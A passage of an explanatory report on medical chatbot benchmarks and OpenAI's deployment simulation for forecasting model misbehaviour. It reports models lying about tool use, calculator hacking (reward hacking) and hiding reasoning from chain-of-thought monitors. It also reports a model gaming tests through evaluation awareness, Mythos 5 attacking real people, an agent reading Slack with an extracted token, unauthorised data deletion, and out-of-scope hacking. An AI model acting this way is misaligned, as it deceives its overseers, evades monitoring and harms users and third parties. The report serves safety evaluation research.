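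More information was lost after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. Participants adopted about 1.33 of them, and only about a third of those they adopted were correct. Bean and colleagues found that replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart.

A rough calculation suggests that participants' poor choices were only part of the problem. If exactly one of the 2.2 suggestions had always been right and participants had picked 1.33 of them at random, they would have included the right one about 60% of the time (1.33 / 2.2). They did so less than 34.5% of the time, so either they chose worse than at random or, more plausibly, the models often left out the right condition because of what participants had told them. The researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand, too few to measure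 how often each kind of failure occurred.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

All three models had done well on MedQA, where the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts, put them in medical language and listed the possible answers. The participants had to do the first two themselves, and the models got no list of answers.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that models owed most of their accuracy to the answer choices. The models, including GPT-4o, averaged 16 correct diagnoses on 60 difficult cases in which they had to question a simulated patient. Resident physicians who questioned the same simulated patient got 29 right, in fewer turns.

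The Oxford researchers also had language models play the participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones and behaved differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found the same problem in customer service, comparing 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the tested agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. A simulated patient that has read the full scenario will probably mention where the pain is, which the real participant forgot to do.

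### Newer models and more expert users

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's models. The researchers also used them without the instructions and interface that a product such as ChatGPT adds, and did not test models that reason before answering. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, although the team plans a similar study in other countries and languages.

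The participants were also healthy people working from a script. Real patients in pain can say where it hurts when asked, but they may also be frightened or in a hurry, so it's unclear whether they would do better or worse.

Newer systems have had mixed results in tests without human users. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The way researchers present the cases may explain part of these errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style prompts with patient-style messages and concluded that the format affects the measured failure rate.

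Models also do worse in longer conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 conversations made up of real patients' questions. GPT-5 did best, but only 41.2% of its answers were fully correct, and the models' rate of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn.

People with medical training seem to benefit more from the models than the participants in the Oxford trial did. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. These studies also used different models and tasks from the Oxford trial, so medical training may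 not explain all of the difference.

Even physicians had trouble recognising bad advice. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if no cited source seemed to support the model, but only 35% of the time if one did. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two randomised trials in which doctors working with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone, so a model's own score does not reliably predict how well a doctor will do with it.

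### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to replace exam questions with conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 scenarios, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Doctors also wrote the rubrics that an LLM judge uses to grade each reply. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and the rest came from physicians trying to make models fail and from existing health search questions, so HealthBench is not a sample of real use. The LLM judge's grades may also differ from a clinician's. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examines how LLM judges and clinicians disagree about whether a medical chatbot's answers are complete.

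Scores rose quickly, with OpenAI reporting 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. But averages can hide dangerous mistakes. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance dropped by a third in the worst case.

By November 2026, HealthBench no longer separated models well. *InclusionMed* ran it on the same eight models, from the small Qwen3.8 27B to GPT-6 Astra, and their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. It therefore left HealthBench out of its index and used HealthBench Professional instead.

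### How OpenAI built HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has 525 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. They cover consultations about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. As in WildBench, the tested model writes the next reply in each conversation.

OpenAI's *Making ChatGPT better for clinicians* describes the conversations as written by physicians. In about a third, the physicians were "red teaming", or deliberately trying to make OpenAI's models fail. The announcement doesn't explain whether physicians wrote the rest during their ordinary work or for the benchmark. The phrase "real clinician chats" in the title of the paper by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues is accurate about who typed the messages, but it does not mean that the chats are a random sample of a usage log. The benchmark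 falls between a usage-derived and a curated evaluation.

Physicians also wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, which gives the judge much more specific guidance than K-Bench's single rubric for all requests. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the paper, explains that at least three physicians checked every example over three rounds of review. A length adjustment keeps models from gaining points just by writing more.

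Because the physicians were advising OpenAI, the company could publish the dataset without exposing messages from unsuspecting users. Outsiders can therefore rerun the test, but publication also raises the risk of contamination.

### Scores of physicians and models

OpenAI asked physicians to respond to conversations in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives their score as 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT with medical search and other tools. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0.

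The comparison with physicians depends on what the rubrics reward. A doctor writing to a colleague may lose credit for leaving out points that both take for granted. A separate study, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), reports that a panel of physicians rated replies by GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's free model at the time, above those written by other physicians. That makes it less likely that the result comes only from the rubrics or the LLM judge, although OpenAI ran both studies.

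*InclusionMed* reran the benchmark on newer models, with eight replies per conversation. It breaks the scores down by the type of work and by the kind of expertise required:

| Model | Diagnosis and assessment | Treatment planning | Patient communication | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
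| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 51.5 | 78.3 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.8 | 39.1 | 61.4 | 21.0 |

GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 in all five types of work. Every conversation belongs to exactly one type, so the model's overall score must also be at least 61.4, well above the physicians' 43.7. The judge was GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, and K-Bench's results suggest that a judge may favour models from its own company. The patient communication scores are imprecise because at most 32 of the 525 conversations are of that type.

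The models differ far more on safety and ethics than on diagnosis. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on diagnosis but more than 41 behind on safety and ethics. An overall score would hide this difference between the two categories.

### How far the selection departs from ordinary use

OpenAI gave the conversations that were hardest for its models 3.5 times their normal weight. This can lower a model's score even though its replies are the same. Suppose 10% of clinicians' chats are hard, and a model scores 20 on those and 60 on the rest. Its average over ordinary use is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60, or 56. If hard chats make up 35% of the test instead, the average falls to 46.

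As with WildBench's difficulty filter, the score no longer estimates the quality of the average reply. The selection also targets the weaknesses of OpenAI's models in particular. The same conversations may be less difficult for other companies' models and for the physicians, so the selection probably did not create GPT-5.4's lead over them.

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, physician advisers tried it in 6,924 conversations during their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. This is consistent with the score of 59.0, because a response can be safe and accurate but still miss many of the points in a rubric. If each conversation contributed one response, the remaining 0.4% would be about 28 responses. Millions of clinicians use ChatGPT every week, so even that rate would produce many bad answers, and a sample of this size can miss rare but serious errors.

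### Testing a reply and testing an interaction

A person gets useful advice from a chatbot only if several steps go right. If any failure spoils the outcome, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(user gives enough detail) × P(reply is right, given that detail) × P(user follows it correctly, given a right reply)

With illustrative values of 70%, 95% and 60%, the result is about 40%. Raising the middle value to 99% adds less than two percentage points. An exam question measures only the middle step, because the examiner supplies the detail and nobody has to act on the answer.

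A logged message is more realistic than an exam question because it lacks the details a real user left out, so graders can check whether the model notices and asks for them. But the user isn't there to answer the model's questions, or to misread or ignore its advice. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays conversation prefixes from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, has the same limit. To measure how users respond, researchers need people who can react to what the model writes.

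Results also depend on who the users are. Clinicians know that the location of a pain matters and can often spot a bad suggestion, so HealthBench Professional is weak evidence of how a layperson would fare. *InclusionMed* found no suitable patient-facing benchmark for its index, and only 79 of the 388 medical benchmarks it surveyed involve several rounds of conversation.

Even in clinicians' chats, models have trouble gathering and clarifying information, the step that failed in the Oxford trial. *InclusionMed* sorted the rubric criteria into eight groups, and its ten leading models typically did worst on the group covering this step, with a median pass rate of 66.1%. OpenAI reports that its physician panel found GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than older models or physicians to fail to ask for needed context.

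User trials take a long time. By the time *Nature Medicine* published the Oxford trial, the models it tested were well out of date, whereas a developer can run HealthBench Professional on a new model before release. Developers could run the benchmark on every version and repeat a user trial often enough to check that better scores still lead to better decisions.

### Do medical benchmarks predict results in practice?

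Evidence about what people do after consulting a chatbot is limited. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of self-diagnosis and of following a chatbot's advice relied largely on what people said they would do rather than what they did.

Scores on HealthBench Professional do not reliably predict performance on other clinical tests. In PhysicianBench, an agent works in a simulated health record system, finding information, carrying out actions such as placing orders, and documenting them. GPT-6 Astra was one of the two strongest models on HealthBench Professional, but it completed only 46% of PhysicianBench's 100 cases, compared with 62% for Claude Fable 5.1. Qwen3.8 Max, the weakest of the ten leading models on HealthBench Professional, completed 53%. The seven-point difference between Qwen and Astra could be due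 to chance, but the 16-point difference between Astra and Fable is less likely to be.

One of the closer links between medical benchmarks and real use comes from OpenAI, which in June 2026 reported better benchmark scores for GPT-5.5 Instant together with results from an automated monitor of ChatGPT's health conversations. Over two months, the share of responses with at least one possible factual error fell by 71%. This suggests the benchmark gains reflected real improvement, but OpenAI compared two periods instead of randomly assigning users to models, so changes in what people asked may also have contributed. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The monitor checks only the facts in the replies, so it cannot detect whether someone with a brain haemorrhage went to hospital.

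## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting misbehaviour from replayed conversations

OpenAI's monitor of health conversations measures how often ChatGPT makes factual errors once people are using the model. With *deployment simulation*, OpenAI tries to estimate such rates before release. It replays logged conversation prefixes with an unreleased model, grades the new replies, and forecasts how many replies in every 100,000 will show a given kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI can check the forecast against real traffic after the release, which is a more direct test of predictive validity than most usage-derived evaluations get.

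### From production evaluations to forecasts

The method grew out of what OpenAI called production evaluations. Three of its researchers, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll, presented these in a December 2025 post as a way to sidestep evaluation awareness and anticipate misalignment. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises, or reasons about, the fact that it is being tested. *Misalignment* here means that a model acts against what its users or developers want, for example by claiming to have done work it hasn't.

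OpenAI then began reporting results from replayed conversations in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It checked GPT-5.2 for deceptive behaviour. For GPT-5.4, in March 2026, it also estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, still calls the method experimental and warns that some estimates have significant biases. It adds that earlier research had managed to predict whether a type of misbehaviour would become much more common, which is easier than predicting its rate.

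Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published the full method in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used traffic from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of the last three.

### The five steps

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It first picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones. WildBench avoided this weighting by keeping one conversation per device, but it is necessary for forecasting how often something will happen.

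In the second step, GPT-5.4 writes the next reply to each prefix in an environment that imitates the real product. In the third step, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list. In the fourth step, OpenAI adds any new kinds to the list, freezes the instructions for an LLM judge, and uses the share of replies that the judge flags in each category as the forecast. In the fifth step, after the release, the same judge uses the same instructions to grade real GPT-5.4 conversations.

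Williams and colleagues write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, and r(5.4) for GPT-5.4's rate in real use. The method works if the two rates are close.

They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or advice, from hate speech to encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking acted as the judge and graded only the final reply. For the other nine categories, it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

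Because the same judge grades both the replays and the real conversations, the comparison tests whether OpenAI can predict what the judge will flag. If the judge wrongly flagged the same kinds of harmless replies in both, the forecast could match the measured rate even though both were too high. OpenAI had validated the judge's instructions for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may be imperfect.

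Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns instead of a single reply in preliminary experiments, but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

### Which conversations the sample contains

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifiable information before the analysis.

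The sample includes only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees' conversations, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which other companies use to build on the models) and the coding agent Codex. It also excludes conversations with attached files, because the researchers' software couldn't process them. All the models are "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

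These exclusions remove much of the usage where a mistake could do serious harm. Enterprise customers and coding agents work on companies' own systems, and people often attach a file when they want help with a contract or a medical report. People may also choose Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions.

Williams and colleagues applied the same filters to the real conversations they used to check the forecasts. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the method works for the part of ChatGPT's traffic that passes the filters, but its accuracy on the rest is unknown.

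### Calculator hacking

The audit in the third step matters because a developer can't write a test for a behaviour it hasn't thought of. One such behaviour appeared in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers intended.

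GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, so GPT-5's logs would not have revealed it. A replay can reveal it because the new model writes the final reply. If GPT-5.1 receives a GPT-5 conversation that ends with a question needing arithmetic, it has the same opportunity to misuse the browser as it would after release. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on such replays and found that it would have detected the behaviour before GPT-5.1 came out.

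The test was retrospective and involved a behaviour that OpenAI already knew about. That behaviour, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was also relatively common. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes it as the misaligned behaviour with the highest rate in the study. Detecting one common behaviour doesn't show how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

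Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The conclusion depends on their untested assumption that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

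### Two simpler ways to forecast

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than one a developer could have made with less work. Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two alternatives. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI already reports results on these in its system cards, but only for harmful content.

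The simulation and Challenging Prompts both draw on usage logs, so comparing them helps show whether to choose log items at random or for their difficulty. It provides little evidence on whether logs are better than expert-written items.

A developer first wants to know whether a problem will get worse. In 13 cases involving harmful content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%), all of which the simulation also got right. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

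Saturation explains part of the gap. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change three times, and Williams and colleagues counted each prediction as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. If small changes are included as well, the results are almost the same, at 17 and 16 out of 24.

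The 92% is also limited as a guide to decisions, because before a release a developer has only the forecasts and cannot know which rates will actually change by a large amount. In the published, rounded rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in harmful content 12 times and got the direction right 10 times. That is still good, but both misses were predicted improvements that did not happen. In one, the simulation predicted that assistance with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half in GPT-5.2, but it rose by about a quarter.

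### How close the predicted rates were

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others and any forecast that gets this broad order right will score well. In GPT-5.4, for example, the judge flagged fabricated facts roughly 150 times as often as remarks about being tested. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

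The simulation does better than the old rates in some categories and much worse in others. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
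| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's clearest success is forecasting how often models lie about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. But five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. In a safety test, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

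### The preregistered tests

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can easily find a comparison that favours their method. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release.

The tests score each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. If p is the forecast and r the real rate, the score is

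L(p) = −[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

and a lower score is better. The researchers subtracted the simple method's score from the simulation's in each category and averaged the differences. They then reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average favoured the simulation at least as strongly. With nine categories there are 512 combinations, and 24 of them did so in the final comparison with Challenging Prompts, which gives a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047. A small p-value means that the advantage would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

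After GPT-5.4's release, the team made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. It did not look at the real rates until the next day, so it made these forecasts without knowing the outcome. After seeing the outcome, the team found two errors that had favoured the simulation. It had miscalculated the estimates from Challenging Prompts and had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

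| Version | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the pipeline update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation therefore narrowly beat Challenging Prompts in the final analysis, with lower scores in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. The forecasts OpenAI had before release did not pass the test.

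Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline for predicting rates. Its scores are failure rates on hard cases, so the team had to convert them into rates for ordinary use by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. A line has two unknowns, so with only three points, a small error in one of them can change the prediction a lot.

The data did not support the claim that the simulation predicts misbehaviour better than the previous model's rates do. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and better by almost as much on lying about tools. These differences nearly cancel, so calculator hacking is the main reason for the simulation's worse average. The fabricated facts category is also doubtful, because OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 card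 that its removal of personal details may cause false alarms there.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is partly built into the comparison, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when the rate changes. A developer might still want the simulation, because repeating the old rate can be accurate on average but can never predict an increase.

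### The 21-fold miss

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which had earlier been the audit's best result. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The simulation had predicted that the rate would fall sharply from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it more than tripled.

A forecast can fail because users' conversations change or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

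r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first part measures the effect of changed conversations by comparing two sets of prefixes in the same replay environment. The second part uses the same model on the same traffic and changes only the environment. Because the parts multiply, an overestimate in one can offset an underestimate in the other.

Changes in the conversations never caused more than about a 2.5-fold error in any category, so the replay environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from the real product, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a browser or file system may have changed since the user wrote.

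The first part of the formula also answers the objection that the replayed conversations, in which GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies, might have gone differently with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's own prefixes contain its own earlier replies, so the 2.5-fold limit includes this effect. But the limit covers only one change between two similar models. A new tool could lead people to ask for things that no earlier conversation contains.

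Using more recent logs may reduce the error. For the typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the biggest changes came with new models. Updates to the models' standing instructions during a deployment may have caused some of that variation. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have been better.

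### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

If a model behaves well because it recognises a safety test, its score doesn't show how it will behave with real users. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI reported that this evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. For *detection*, a separate copy of the model read a finished conversation and decided whether it came from real use or a test. For *verbalised awareness*, a monitor searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment evaluation. The third, broader measure, *metagaming*, covers any reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model.

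| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test | Verbalised awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detection rate was 98.9% on a private OpenAI question-answering test and 99.5% on a private OpenAI coding test. The detector seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

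Detection does little harm to a mathematics score, because a model that recognises an AIME problem as a contest problem still has to solve it. For a test of honesty, the other two measures are more worrying. Detection shows that a model could behave differently in a test, while the other two provide evidence that the model was thinking about the test as it chose what to do. On those two measures, the replays stayed close to real use and far below the alignment tests.

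The 26.8% for scheming tests comes mostly from one large test, in which a model can sabotage safety research. GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 43.7% of those runs, but never did so in eight of the other 14 scheming tests. Verbalised evaluation awareness therefore depends heavily on the test, and some hand-built tests produce none.

The close match in detection is also expected, since everything in a replay except the last reply is a real conversation. An average over all conversations could still hide awareness in the few where a model has something to gain by misbehaving. Two of the three measures depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, so they miss any awareness it doesn't write down.

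Newer models make the problem more pressing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure comes from AISI's own test scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the model would do so in a replayed conversation.

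It also doesn't show whether the thought changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

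A model that believes it is in a simulation can also behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the incident and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model may therefore use the belief that nothing is real as an excuse, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has mentioned a simulation.

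### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has kept using the method, but few of its later forecasts have been scored. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that improvements to the method had changed the replay software too much since April for a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts.

OpenAI also changed the comparison in the July card. It replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and GPT-5.5 itself, then compared the two sets of replays. Faults in the replay environment affect both sets, so their effects should partly cancel. GPT-5.5's replayed rates differed from its real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance.

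In the card, OpenAI forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that unsafe replies about mental health will fall by about 40%. It also expects about 30% fewer cases in which the model misrepresents its work and 10% fewer in which it conceals uncertainty. OpenAI treated a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for testing about 20 categories. About two changes would meet that threshold by chance alone, so some of these four may not be real.

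Challenging Prompts showed a different problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as safe as GPT-5.5 on sexual content, but its share of safe replies on gore was 70.8%, down from 80.0% for GPT-5.5. Both results can be correct, because a model can respond less safely to the hardest requests for gore while its rate of unsafe replies in ordinary use barely changes.

OpenAI also found no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 Sol replays. The earlier 21-fold miss makes this result less reassuring, although the environment has improved since.

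OpenAI's best-supported forecast came from replaying its own staff's coding sessions. In these replays, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI later saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was not purely a forecast.

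OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the exercise on 54,218 internal coding tasks, with another language model imitating the tools. The judge flagged such actions in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, flags for credential searches became more common. The card's main safety and alignment sections contain neither a new forecast for ChatGPT traffic nor a comparison of the July forecasts with what happened.

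Evaluation awareness was higher in these replays than in the June study. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced those sessions, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the replay. In tasks where neither model showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that stated awareness does not explain its better result.

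Some of the drop in flags could reflect reasoning that reveals less, and this is harder to rule out. The judge finds misbehaviour partly by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Actions such as deleting data are visible without the reasoning, but a model's intention to deceive often isn't.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

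Even with a perfect replay and a perfect judge, a test can't detect a failure that none of the sampled conversations provokes. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance that it never appears in N independent conversations is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). This chance falls to 5% when Np = ln 20, or about 3. A tester who finds no failures in N conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/N, which is three in a million for a sample of a million conversations.

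Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. In a million replays, the expected number of failures is 0.1, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or just under 10%. A 95% chance of seeing one would require about 30 million replays. Yet a billion real conversations, about one for each of ChatGPT's users, would contain around 100 such failures.

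If the judge catches only half of the real cases, the bound doubles to 6/N. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would also raise 100 false alarms in a million replays, and a single real case would be easy to overlook among them. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Weighted sampling could stretch this limit. The tester divides the traffic into groups, replays more conversations from the risky ones, and then corrects for having done so:

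r = Σ w(h) × r(h)

Here w(h) is group h's share of real traffic and r(h) is the failure rate found within it. Suppose all cases of the one-in-ten-million failure occur in the 1% of conversations that involve passwords. Within that group the rate is one in 100,000, so a million replays from it would contain about ten cases. Multiplying that rate by the group's share, 0.01, gives the overall rate of one in ten million.

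Weighted sampling works only if the tester knows which kinds of conversation are likely to produce the failure. A failure outside the chosen group is at least as hard to find as before. The few ordinary conversations in the sample also each carry a large weight, so one unexpected case can distort the estimate. Williams and colleagues suggest weighted sampling as future work, but warn that it would not help with dangers from abilities too new to come up in old conversations.

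Developers therefore still need stress tests, which create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to turn up in a log. One reason is that attackers keep looking for the requests a model handles worst, so developers can infer little about what attackers can achieve from the failure rate in ordinary use.

The GPT-6 Astra card shows how stress tests and replayed conversations complement each other. In one stress test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding system. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, GPT-6 Astra still overstepped its instructions in replays of coding sessions, which contained 34 severe flags. In one flagged case, a user had asked why notifications were arriving twice, and the model extracted a service's secret token and used it to read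 Slack messages.

AISI's stress test found a kind of misbehaviour that the replays did not. It placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, the model acted outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, including by attacking open-source software projects. When the rules more explicitly prohibited internet use, it still acted outside the scope in two of 500. The model often considered that the scenario might be simulated, so AISI can't say how it would act in reality. Ordinary coding sessions almost never present such an opportunity, and none of the 54,218 replays produced a flag at the highest severity level.

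## Extending the replay method to agents and outside auditors

OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts left out coding agents, and only OpenAI could make the forecasts because only it has the logs. Williams and colleagues tried to address both limits by building a substitute for the tools that agents use and testing whether old public conversations could replace private traffic.

### Why agent sessions are hard to replay

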